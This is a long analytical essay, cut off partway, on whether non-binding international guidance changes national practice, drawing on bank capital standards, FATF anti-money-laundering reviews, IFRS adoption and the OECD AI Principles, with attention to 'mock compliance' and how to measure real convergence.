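# When non-binding international guidance changes national AI safety practice

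## What non-binding guidance is, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for international principles, standards or codes that states agree on or endorse without being legally required to follow them. For example, bank supervisors agree on how much capital a bank should hold, finance ministries on how to catch money launderers, and food officials on how much pesticide residue a tomato may carry. Since 2019, governments have also endorsed several sets of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Some soft law seems to have changed how countries regulate, and some has had little effect.

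After two countries endorse the same text, one country's regulator might write new rules, inspect firms and fine some of them, and the firms change what they do, while the other country's government only cites the text in a strategy paper, without anyone changing what they do.

AI legislation offers a recent case. More than 40 countries, including Italy and Australia, have endorsed the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly high-income states. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes what Italy and Australia had done by the turn of 2026. Italy had passed an AI law in September 2025 to complement the European Union's binding AI Act, while Australia had no AI-specific statute and relied on voluntary ethics principles and official guidance. The AI Act would have applied in Italy whatever Italian ministers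 thought of the OECD, so Italy's law doesn't show that the principles had an effect there. Nor does Australia's lack of a statute show that they failed, because the presence or absence of a statute is very little evidence of how companies in either country test their systems. To judge whether guidance worked, we have to decide where to look for change and then work out what caused it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

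The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is drafting a definition of non-binding agreements. In June, Fife (2026) presented the provisional wording in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The definition covers written agreements among states or international organisations that do not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The drafters included "as such" because these agreements can still influence how courts read a treaty and can have binding effects under a country's own law.

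Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, although other provisions can contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers weigh the text and its circumstances as a whole, and a title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the matter. The draft also covers agreements between government agencies, which matters here because central banks and supervisors, rather than foreign ministries, negotiate banking standards.

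Whether a text is binding is only one of its properties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places international rules on three scales.

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state. A state that suffers from the breach of a binding rule can bring a legal claim and seek a remedy. Under a non-binding text it can only argue, complain and apply political pressure.
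- Precision is how unambiguously the rule specifies the conduct it requires.
- Delegation is how much authority states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. So "non-binding" and "high-level" are different properties, though people often treat them as one. High-level guidance states aims or principles and leaves each country to choose the rules and methods. A binding treaty can do that too. For example, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Abbott and colleagues point out that some treaty commitments are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them.

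Banking offers the opposite combination, a precise target that no treaty required. In July 1988 the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices, now the Basel Committee, confirmed a target for banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, with at least half of that capital in equity and published reserves. A supervisor could calculate from a bank's accounts whether it met the target. Nobody can do the same calculation for "robustness, security and safety", one of the OECD's five AI principles.

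Governments sometimes write exact rules without making them binding because each country is content to follow them as long as the others do. They may also do this when a binding rule lacks political support.

A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues imagine motorists who normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. A sign saying "drive slowly" would slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. Still, vague rules carry a particular risk between states, where few courts or agencies have the power to interpret them, so the governments whose conduct a rule addresses usually decide what it means.

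The same article separates legal form from effect. If the definition of hard or soft law included whether states comply, it couldn't be used to test whether legal form affects compliance. The article leaves that question open and calls for evidence.

### The standard-setters compared here

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Under its *Charter*, the committee's decisions have no legal force, but members commit to putting its standards into domestic rules by agreed dates and to having the results reviewed.

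The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which ministers founded in 1989, writes the Recommendations that countries use to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. FATF's *Mandate* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, yet member jurisdictions commit to implement the Recommendations fully and to accept peer review. Officials from other countries assess each member using a common method, and FATF publishes the findings.

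The OECD hosts the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which reviews how well tax authorities share information, and the Inclusive Framework, which tries to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax places. In the profit-shifting project, a "minimum standard" is non-binding, but members commit to implementing it and having their implementation reviewed. Texts without that commitment have the weaker labels "common approach" and "best practice".

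The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, sets food standards that range from general hygiene principles to exact residue limits. Abbott and colleagues group it with bodies that issue technical rules, often as recommendations, in areas where countries mainly need to coordinate.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), managing its risks includes training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or release, protection against misuse and theft of the model, and monitoring after release.

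All of this guidance initially imposed little or no legal obligation, so differences in legal force can explain only part of any difference in results. The fields differ much more in precision and delegation. Basel, FATF and the OECD tax bodies review their members, while Codex writes standards but does not run peer reviews of national practice. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an international standard-setter for frontier AI and named FATF among its possible models, which is one reason to find out how well FATF's methods work.

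### From endorsement to outcome

Guidance has a long way to travel before it affects anything outside a ministry. The table follows the 1988 capital agreement along that way.

| Step | What has to happen | The 1988 capital agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A government or agency declares its support | Central bank governors endorse the text in July 1988 |
| Formal adoption in rules | The government writes the standard into laws, rules or official guidance | US agencies issue final rules in 1989 |
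| Enforcement | Officials check firms and act on breaches | Supervisors examine capital ratios and order weak banks to raise them |
| Conduct | Firms change what they do | Banks raise equity, keep profits or cut risky lending |
| Outcome | The harm becomes rarer or smaller | Fewer banks fail, or failures cost less |

The two dated entries come from UNCTAD's *The basle agreement of July 1988 on international convergence of capital measurement* (1989), which lists the governors of the Group of Ten countries and Luxembourg as endorsers, and from a US regulatory page, *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. The other three entries describe what would have to happen for the agreement to work, and they need separate evidence. (Formal adoption, as a term, covers endorsement too. The table splits it because a signature costs so much less than a statute.)

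Claims about influence often rest on the top row. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) ranks UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, as "unquestionably the most influential actor" in its survey of AI governance, partly because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has 193 signatories. That number measures reach, and would be the same if no signatory had changed a rule. Pasqua's figure belongs one row further down. It counts more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, that the OECD's policy observatory lists as aligned with the OECD's principles. This is better evidence, but a national strategy can align with a principle even if its drafters had never read it.

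FATF's record shows how wide the gap can be between committing to guidance and carrying it out. By April 2019, 205 jurisdictions had committed to its standards and to peer evaluation, according to Regulation Asia's *FATF* (2019). That same month, FATF ministers conceded in its mandate that few countries had fully demonstrated that their authorities could get accurate and timely information on who really owns companies. FATF can detect this gap because its reviewers rate whether the required laws exist (technical compliance) separately from whether they produce the intended results (effectiveness). Five years later, FATF ministers again reported gaps in effective implementation, alongside significant progress.

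Shared vocabulary can also hide differences in practice. When the OECD reviewed its *Recommendation on the Governance of Clinical Trials* in 2020, it found that a very high percentage of adherents had started to adopt the risk-based oversight that the text recommends, but that they might still interpret "risk-based" differently. Shared numerical standards can hide differences too, though to a lesser degree. In explaining how it would judge the capital of foreign banks, the Federal Reserve Board (1992) noted that countries differ in their accounting practices and in the instruments that banks issue, and that the Basel agreement is premised on accepting such differences. Two banks that both report a capital ratio of 8 per cent may therefore hold somewhat different cushions against loss.

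The two results that matter most are real convergence and nominal adoption. Real convergence means that enforced rules and actual conduct in different countries become more alike, in the direction the guidance sets, so both the enforcement and conduct rows must change. Nominal adoption means formal adoption that leaves enforcement and conduct largely as they were. The political scientist Andrew Walter calls the deliberate kind "mock compliance", one of four kinds of compliance failure he distinguishes.

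Many real cases fall between these two. A regulator may start inspecting firms years before the firms respond, or large exporters may follow a standard that their government has never enacted. A country assessed two years after endorsement may be only halfway there. The definition of real convergence deliberately excludes the last row, because banks everywhere could hold exactly the capital a standard prescribes and still fail if it prescribes too little.

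### Why convergence does not prove that guidance worked

Suppose twenty countries endorse a standard, and ten years later their enforced rules and their firms' conduct look much more alike. The standard may have caused this, but there are several other possible explanations.

A shared crisis can lead governments to adopt similar policies at the same time. *Between a Soft and a Hard Place* (Cristina Elena Popa Tache and Cătălin-Silviu Săraru, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) argues that the adoption of Basel III, the later and stricter bank capital standards, is inseparable from the 2008 financial crisis. The Group of 20 made financial stability its priority, created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate the standard-setters, and gave the non-binding Basel texts political backing. Governments that had just rescued their banks would probably have raised capital requirements even without Basel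 III. It is much less clear how far they would have raised them or whether they would have chosen similar formulas.

Countries also copy large neighbours and trading partners. The same two writers, drawing on an International Monetary Fund working paper, report that regulators outside the EU often adopt European standards so that their firms keep access to international markets. If those standards resemble the Basel ones, an outside observer will see convergence on Basel even though the regulator was following the EU.

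Binding regional law is harder to classify, because it can be either a rival explanation for a change in practice or the means by which guidance takes effect. The European Central Bank builds guidelines from the EU's banking authority into what it expects of banks, as Völkerrechtsblog describes, and so passes on standards that began in Basel. A bank in Frankfurt then follows a Basel standard because European law and its supervisor require it, though the Basel text may well explain what the rule contains.

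Italy's position on AI is even less clear. Pasqua traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. These non-binding guidelines do seem to have shaped binding law, but they were the EU's own, and it is hard to say how much the OECD principles added.

Finally, the guidance may describe what its drafters already did. The Basel Committee's "sound practices" documents, for example, generally set out practices it has observed in use. Supervisors who already work that way comply on the day of publication without changing anything. The same problem arises with other guidance, because officials from countries with developed rules tend to do much of the drafting, and they have good reason to prefer a text that resembles their own rules. High compliance among the drafters is therefore weak evidence of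 influence. A change is stronger evidence if it happens in a country that had different rules beforehand and took no part in the drafting.

Abbott and colleagues acknowledged "considerable difficulty in identifying the causal effects of legalization", because states also comply out of concern for reciprocity, their reputation and institutions they value. *Soft Law as a New Mode of Governance*, a legal study of European and international practice, likewise finds that some factors behind compliance don't depend on whether a norm is hard or soft. Judging each case therefore means asking what regulators and firms would have done if nobody had written the text.

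### What a useful comparison needs

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the guidance, but a decent comparison can approximate it. The comparison needs a baseline, a comparison group and a measure of conduct.

The baseline records what regulators and firms did before the guidance could affect them, which often means before it was published. The capital agreement appeared in July 1988, but the committee had set out its proposals in a paper in December 1987. A bank that expected the new ratio could have started raising capital in spring 1988. A study that took its baseline in late 1988 would miss that response and understate the effect.

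The comparison group shows what happened where the guidance did not apply. An invented example gives the arithmetic. Say that average capital ratios rise from 7 to 10 per cent in countries that endorsed a standard, and from 7 to 9 per cent in countries that did not. The first group gained 3 points, but the second gained 2 without endorsing anything, so the most natural estimate of the standard's effect is

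(10 − 7) − (9 − 7) = 1 percentage point.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have gained the same 2 points without the standard. That assumption fails if countries endorsed the standard because they already planned to raise capital, or because their compliance cost (the cost to firms and agencies of changing their conduct to follow the standard) was low. In both cases the estimate overstates the guidance's effect. It can also understate the effect if non-endorsers copied the standard informally, because the guidance then caused part of their 2-point gain.

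Wide adoption makes the comparison harder. With 205 jurisdictions committed to FATF's standards and 193 signatories to UNESCO's recommendation, almost no countries remain outside to compare with. Researchers can instead compare countries reviewed early with those reviewed later, or firms just inside the scope of a rule with firms just outside it. They can also ask whether a country acted on the provisions that reviewers check and neglected the rest of the same text. None of these is as good as a comparison with countries that haven't adopted the guidance, though the last does hold the country constant.

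The measure of conduct is usually the weakest part of a study. Laws are public and easy to count, so researchers count them. Finding out whether a country or firm follows a standard takes more work, and how much more varies enormously from one standard to another. An outsider can start checking a bank's capital ratio from its published accounts, though the accounting differences that worried the Federal Reserve complicate this. To learn whether the same bank asks who is behind a shell company, somebody has to read its customer files or pose as a customer.

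## The case that guidance without penalties produces mostly nominal adoption

Governments can adopt a standard without following it because it is hard for outsiders to see inside a bank or a ministry. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, argued that governments tend to do this when a standard is expensive to follow. The evidence came from East Asia, where most governments had pledged to adopt international financial standards after the region's 1997–98 crisis.

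Officials in rich countries mostly blamed that crisis on weak supervision of banks and companies. Their remedy was twelve "key standards" in areas such as bank supervision, accounting, corporate governance and money laundering. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank would assess countries against them, and officials expected investors to favour the countries that did well. No treaty required anyone to comply. But Indonesia, Korea and Thailand had borrowed from the IMF on condition that they carry out reforms, so they were under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests.

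### Why a government would adopt a standard and not enforce it

The argument concerns standards that are stricter than a country's existing rules, such as one that requires banks to admit sooner that a loan has gone bad. Banks with many bad loans must then find new capital or close, and their customers lose credit, all within a year or two. The benefit, a lower chance of a future crisis, is uncertain, may take many years to arrive, and is spread across the whole population. So hardly anyone has a strong reason to defend the standard against the few people it would badly hurt. Healthy banks might like to see their weaker rivals disciplined, but a bank that faces closure will lobby harder. Even a finance ministry that favours strict supervision may resist the standard if it has to pay for the rescues.

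Foreign investors and the IMF, meanwhile, want the government to adopt the standard. They can easily find out whether it has passed a law, but would struggle to find out whether a supervisor accepted a generous valuation of a half-empty office block. The government can therefore get much of the credit by passing the law, while avoiding much of the cost by enforcing it laxly. The weak banks can support the law too if they expect leniency.

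A financial crisis increases the outside pressure on a country to adopt international standards, but it also leaves banks with more bad loans, which makes complying more expensive. Walter therefore expected the gap between law and practice to be widest in the countries that had suffered the worst crises, which are also the countries where better supervision would matter most.

The official assessments did little to close this gap. Countries could decline an assessment or keep the results private, and published reports could leave out information that might move markets. By February 2004, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no assessments, and the United States had published one, on fiscal transparency. The IMF also had reasons to keep quiet, because announcing that a country's banks were short of capital could start a bank run and damage the IMF's relations with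 the government. Investors who suspect that compliance is pretended won't necessarily punish it. *Governing Finance* (2008), Walter's later book on the subject, explains that they may tolerate it as long as they expect the government to bail out local firms.

### Four kinds of failure, and two kinds of cost

Walter distinguishes four points at which compliance with a rule can break down. The rule might be that a bank must classify a loan as bad once the borrower is three months behind on payments.

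- Ratification failure: the legislature never passes the rule, because its opponents have the votes to block it.
- Regulatory forbearance: the rule is law, but the government deliberately holds back from enforcing it, for example by letting insolvent banks stay open.
- Administrative failure: the government wants the rule enforced, but its officials cannot or will not do it. They may lack skills or money, take bribes, or fear that closing a bank will expose their own past negligence.
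- Private defection: the banks evade the rule, perhaps by lending a struggling borrower the money for the next payment.

Outsiders can see a ratification failure, but they struggle to tell the other three kinds of failure apart. A government can deliberately underfund a supervisor and then blame it for failing. If the government has promised reforms to the IMF, it has a strong incentive to hide its own choice in this way.

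Forbearance comes closest to what the 2008 book calls mock compliance, and it also occurs outside Asia. In the 1980s, American regulators relaxed accounting standards for savings and loan institutions that were failing because interest rates had risen, betting that rates would fall again.

Walter uses two costs to predict where the gap between law and practice will be largest: the compliance cost to private firms, and the monitoring cost to outsiders of finding out whether a country or firm really follows the standard.

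| | Low compliance cost | High compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low monitoring cost | IMF standards for publishing economic data | (no example given) |
| High monitoring cost | Other standards on openness about economic policy | Bank supervision, corporate governance, accounting, money laundering |

The prediction is that mock compliance will be most common in the bottom right-hand corner, where standards are expensive to follow and hard to check. The cell for standards that are expensive to follow but easy to check is empty, so it is hard to know whether governments cheat because compliance is expensive or because nobody can see them cheating.

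### The data standard and the accounting standards

The test in the 2004 paper compares standards from opposite corners of the grid. The IMF's 1996 Special Data Dissemination Standard sets out which economic statistics a government should publish. It places almost no burden on private firms, and the IMF posts online whether each country meets its specifications. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules for company reports, are a burden for firms that would rather not disclose much, and even experts have trouble judging how closely a country follows them.

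Walter counted 18 countries that had gone through major banking crises in the previous decade. By the end of 2003, 14 of them (78 per cent) met the data standard, but only one (6 per cent) had fully adopted IFRS or the American accounting rules, which Walter treats as equivalent. Among ten East Asian economies, eight met the data standard and none had fully adopted either set of accounting rules. Seven of those ten are also among the 18, so the second comparison adds little.

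These large differences support the theory less than they appear to. Across all countries with data, the two rates were nearly the same, at 29 per cent for the data standard and 30 per cent for accounting. The gap appears only in groups such as emerging markets and crisis countries. That may be because the data standard was written for countries seeking access to international capital markets, and many IMF members had little reason to bother with it.

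A more serious problem is that the accounting figure measures only formal adoption. A country that openly declines to adopt IFRS is not engaging in mock compliance. If mock compliance had been widespread in accounting, we would expect many countries to have adopted the standards and few to follow them. Walter recognises that pressure to adopt IFRS was fairly weak, and that the count ignores countries that had moved part of the way. The measure of success for the IMF's data standards is generous, because the IMF could do little to check the quality of the data that governments posted. In *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, a thesis on the Basel capital accord in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Chey (2006) complained that most compliance studies of the time looked only at formal measures.

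### Capital ratios that did not mean what they said

Bank capital is a better test because nearly every country had formally adopted the standard. In a World Bank survey that Walter cites, 90 per cent of countries reported adopting the Basel minimum of 8 per cent. Walter compares official capital ratios from early 2002 with the financial strength ratings that the credit agency Moody's gave the same countries' banks in March 2003. The ratings run from A (strongest) to E (weakest) and exclude any help a bank might get from its government.

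| Banks in | Average official capital ratio | Moody's strength rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

Indonesian banks reported over 50% more capital relative to their risks than American banks did, but Moody's gave them its lowest grade. Thai banks also reported a higher ratio than American banks and had a far worse rating.

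This mismatch does not prove that regulators were lenient, because a bank with plenty of real capital can still be weak if it is losing money, and the ratings came a year after the ratios. Better evidence is how regulators let banks calculate the ratio. When a loan goes bad, the bank should set money aside against the loss, which reduces its capital. If the regulator lets the bank keep treating the loan as good, the capital stays on the books.

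Thailand did this fairly openly. From April 2000, a bank that had renegotiated a bad loan could in some cases count it as sound immediately, whereas American rules required six months of repayments first. Such rules made a large difference to the reported health of Thai Danu Bank, a Thai subsidiary of the Singaporean bank DBS. Singapore's regulator made DBS disclose how Thai Danu would look under Singapore's rules. At the end of 2001, bad loans were 5.8 per cent of Thai Danu's lending by Thai standards and 27.7 per cent by Singapore's, which was enough to make the bank insolvent under Singapore's rules, though it was solvent under Thailand's.

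Some invented figures show how that can happen. A bank has lent 1,000, has already provided for 58 of bad loans, and reports capital of 100. Reclassifying the loans raises the bad ones from 58 to 277. If the bank must set aside half the value of each, it needs

(277 − 58) × 0.5 = 109.5

in extra provisions, which is more than all its capital.

The Thai Danu comparison is the most convincing evidence in the paper, since it holds the bank, the loans and the date constant and changes only the rules. It covers a single bank, though Walter found much the same at another Thai bank with a Singaporean owner. The comparison also suggests that the standard was partly at fault. The 1988 capital agreement was weak on what banks had to set aside for bad loans and on what could count as capital, so a country could apply its exact 8 per cent with very forgiving definitions, and Thailand was arguably following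 the text.

Japan used the same looseness. More than half of the core capital of its major banks consisted of deferred tax assets, mostly past losses that a bank can use to reduce tax on future profits. These have value only if the bank makes profits, so they are a poor cushion against a large loss. The credit agency Fitch judged that applying the American limit on them would probably have forced most of Japan's important banks to close, recapitalise or be nationalised. In 2003 the auditors of Resona, a major bank, refused to accept its valuation of these assets. Resona's capital ratio collapsed overnight and the government had to bail it out. Regulators had understandable reasons for not being stricter earlier, and Walter thinks their forbearance was in many ways justifiable.

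Singapore and Hong Kong, by contrast, set their minimum ratios at 12 per cent. Walter attributes this to their milder crises, which left their banks able to meet strict rules, and to their wish to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. Neither wealth nor an independent regulator can explain the difference, because Japan was also rich and a deputy prime minister headed Singapore's regulator.

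Malcolm Cook offers a different explanation, based on a comparison of how five Southeast Asian countries opened their banking sectors to competition after the crisis. Singapore and the Philippines, the least affected, liberalised further, while Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia resisted. Cook attributes this mainly to each country's political system and earlier commitment to nationalist banking policies, and less to the depth of the crisis. The same political differences could also explain how the countries enforced capital rules, though that is a different matter from opening a market. With so few countries to compare, nobody can cleanly separate these explanations.

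The 2008 book examined fewer countries in more depth. According to its table of contents, it covers banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both subjects in Malaysia, and both plus financial disclosure in Korea. Walter found varying degrees of mock compliance in these countries and traced it to the severity of the crisis and to lasting features of Asian business such as family ownership. *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* similarly concludes that those involved in corporate governance "generally feign compliance". Later researchers have measured bank supervision more directly and looked for mock compliance in tax, and the sections on those fields discuss their results.

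### When high compliance shows only that little was asked

Defenders of non-binding guidance might reply that states usually keep their international commitments, even without penalties for breaking them. A group of scholars found this for treaties in the 1990s. They attributed most lapses to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control, and recommended help and transparency instead of sanctions.

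Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion that enforcement was unnecessary. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals did any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less pick easier music, and governments likewise avoid signing agreements they expect to break. High compliance may only show that the agreements were easy to keep.

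What needs measuring is the difficulty of the music, which Downs and colleagues call the "depth of cooperation". In practice this means how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs if left alone. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by cheating while the other keeps its word. The only deterrent is that the other side will stop cooperating for a while. In simplified form, the agreement holds if

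G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Here G is the one-off gain from cheating, L is what the cheater loses in each period of punishment, T is the number of those periods, and δ is the value of next period's benefits relative to this period's. With δ at 0.95, as in the article, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

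Several well-known treaties are shallow by this measure. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both countries had planned. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it.

Oil tankers provide the contrast. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where inspectors could rarely catch violators, and discharges were many times the legal limit. After 1978, the rules required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

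This rule is costly to follow but easy to check, a combination missing from the East Asian grid. It suggests that high cost alone doesn't make a standard fail. But the penalties became tougher at the same time, so the effect of visibility is hard to isolate. Downs and colleagues think that visibility and tougher penalties were both necessary.

They were writing about binding treaties, but their argument applies at least as well to non-binding texts, because governments choose those too. Together with the East Asian evidence, it makes the sceptics' case strong. High compliance with undemanding guidance is weak evidence that it changed practice, and governments will adopt demanding guidance that carries no penalty while leaving practice largely alone.

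The sceptic's argument becomes circular if it treats compliance as proof that a standard was undemanding, because no example of compliance could then count against it. A standard's depth has to be measured separately, and Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions at the time of signing or the trend beforehand. They also acknowledge that two treaties without enforcement provisions are difficult cases for their argument. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the other cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 per cent, although the Soviet Union's collapse makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaties. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic transitions and ideas have together done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

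### What happened to the accounting standards later

The 6 per cent figure in the accounting comparison dates from 2003, before most of the move to IFRS. Very few jurisdictions even permitted IFRS at the start of the century, according to the IFRS Foundation's *The Global Financial Reporting Language* (2016). By 2017, 126 of the 150 jurisdictions in the Foundation's *Pocket Guide to IFRS Standards* (2017) required the standards for all or most domestic listed companies.

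Korea, one of the four countries in the 2008 book, was part of this movement. It announced a plan in 2007 and made IFRS compulsory for listed companies from 2011, hoping to improve investors' opinion of Korean accounts, as the IFRS Foundation's *Adoption and Implementation in Korea* recounts. Unlisted companies that need an external audit still use Korean rules unless they opt for IFRS, according to the Foundation's *South Korea* (2024). The government imposed the standard on the firms with most to gain from foreign investors' trust and spared many of the others. This fits an explanation based on compliance costs fairly well, but it also shows that a government can change its mind about whether the benefits of compliance justify those costs.

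All of these figures count formal adoption. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) examined what adoption achieved, using data on share trading in 56 countries between 2001 and 2009. It measured liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share, which should improve when investors trust company accounts. Across all the countries, compulsory IFRS had little effect. Liquidity rose by 18 to 23 per cent in five European countries (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) that had strengthened the enforcement of financial reporting at the same time.

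Countries with strong legal systems that adopted IFRS without strengthening enforcement saw little or no benefit. In the five countries that did both, liquidity improved even for firms that had already been using IFRS voluntarily, so a switch of standard cannot explain those firms' gain. Liquidity also rose in Japan, which strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS. This is good evidence that adoption by itself does little. However, liquidity is an indirect measure of whether firms follow the rules, and Christensen and colleagues caution that other changes, such as new audit regulation, may have contributed. In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, Barth and Israeli (2013) interpret the same results as evidence that both the standards and the enforcement mattered.

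Practice in different countries does not necessarily converge over time, either. Most major Asian economies have adopted stewardship codes for institutional investors, an idea that began in Britain, and boards across the region now include independent directors. Yet an Oxford Law Blogs post (2024) reports that countries often put these similar-looking arrangements to very different uses. *Faux Convergence in Asian Corporate Governance* (2024), the research behind that post, attributes the differences to local purposes. These arrangements may be quite active, so "mock" is the wrong word for them, but they do not make conduct in different countries more alike.

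Walter thought demanding standards might still encourage serious reform in the long run by weakening the domestic groups that oppose it. Nominal adoption is dangerous in the meantime, though, because deregulation is safe only if supervision is real. After the crisis, the IMF pressed Indonesia, Korea and Thailand to deregulate finance further while they were adopting the new standards. Where supervision existed mostly on paper, banks gained freedom to take risks before anyone could restrain them.

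## The case that outside pressure makes guidance work, and the case that learning does

Two other groups of scholars think non-binding guidance can change what regulators and firms do. One group credits outside pressure, arguing that a government follows a standard because large markets, investors or lenders would make refusal expensive. The other credits learning, arguing that most governments mean to keep their commitments, and that officials get better at keeping them and at writing standards by comparing what they have tried. The disagreement matters most when a country falls behind. The first group would make that more expensive, while the second would ask what went wrong and offer help.

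### Who gains from copying, and who suffers from a refusal

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, develops the pressure argument as it applies to financial rules. The argument starts from American dominance of finance. The American stock market made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets, and about 85 per cent of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. American regulators could therefore write rules to suit their own economy and keep them even if no other country adopted them. Simmons takes those rules as given and asks how other countries respond.

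How a dominant market's new rule spreads depends on whether other countries gain by copying it, and on whether their refusal would harm that market. Regulators copy the rule without pressure when their countries gain from it. If countries gain by refusing and their refusal does harm, the dominant country has a reason to apply political pressure. It can bargain directly with one or two troublesome countries, but if the harmful business would then move elsewhere, an international body that can monitor and punish many countries at once is more useful.

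These two conditions give four cases.

| | Refusal would seriously harm the dominant market | Refusal would do it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body informs and trains | Accounting for listed companies: markets spread the rule, and an international body lends it legitimacy |
| Others gain by refusing | Money laundering: political pressure spreads the rule, and an international body monitors and punishes | Sharing information about securities fraud: little convergence, and a weak international body |

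American and British banking regulators first agreed on a common definition of capital, and the other large economies then accepted their approach with minor changes. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France worried that their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. Smaller countries had similar worries. The governor of Australia's central bank said that banks in countries that didn't follow "risk being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". By 1994, all 129 countries in one survey had some capital requirement, and 92 per cent reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's.

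Money laundering creates the opposite incentive. When the United States tightens its reporting rules, countries that protect banking secrecy gain customers, and the fewer such countries remain, the better the terms each can demand. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even mild rules on reporting suspicious activity made them less competitive. In 1988 the US Congress tried to act alone. It told the Treasury to negotiate with other governments so that foreign banks would record cash deposits above $10,000, and it let the president shut uncooperative banks out of the American clearing system. This achieved little, partly because of Treasury opposition and fear of retaliation against American banks. FATF, founded the following year, could pressure many countries at once, and it later published lists of those it judged uncooperative.

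Accounting standards spread without such pressure. Companies that wanted to sell shares in New York had to report under American rules, and the results could be embarrassing. When Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 results under those rules, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Other European companies voluntarily adopted American or international rules to reach foreign investors. Most countries later converged on a common set of standards, IFRS, rather than on the American rules.

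The fraud case fits Simmons's model worst. Regulators have no commercial reason to give foreign prosecutors confidential information about their own firms, and Simmons thought refusal would do the United States little harm. Yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements to share information, typically memoranda with no legal force. Simmons concluded that she had probably underestimated the harm. She may well be right, but a model can fit almost any result if its user can revise the estimate of harm afterward. Simmons acknowledges that the real difficulty is measuring such harm in advance.

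The evidence against the model would be clearer if a costly rule spread widely without anyone applying pressure, or if countries ignored a rule they had an obvious commercial reason to copy.

The model mainly explains why countries adopt rules. It explains much less about whether they enforce them, because the incentive to copy extends only to what outsiders can see. Simmons left open how well Asian countries would implement the capital standards, and Walter's evidence suggests that several did so badly.

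The model also implies that the international text may cause little of the change, since companies seeking American investors would have changed their accounts anyway. An international body matters most where refusing a rule is both profitable and harmful, because markets will not spread the rule there.

### Agreement among the largest markets

Drezner extends the argument beyond finance in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He argues that the United States and the European Union have the most power over global regulation because they have the largest internal markets, and that effective global governance follows if their governments agree on a rule. His earlier paper, *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (2005), uses a simple game-theoretic model to argue that great powers largely determine how far national policies converge.

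Drezner was arguing against the idea that globalisation pushes every country towards the same policies. In a 2007 debate on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, he pointed out that countries have converged in some fields but not in others, although globalisation affects them all. The difference must come from something that varies between fields, which Drezner thinks is whether the great powers agree. Where they don't, the result may be what he calls "sham standards", which Kal Raustiala's contribution to the debate, *Globalization and Global Governance*, describes as rules too loose to have any real effect.

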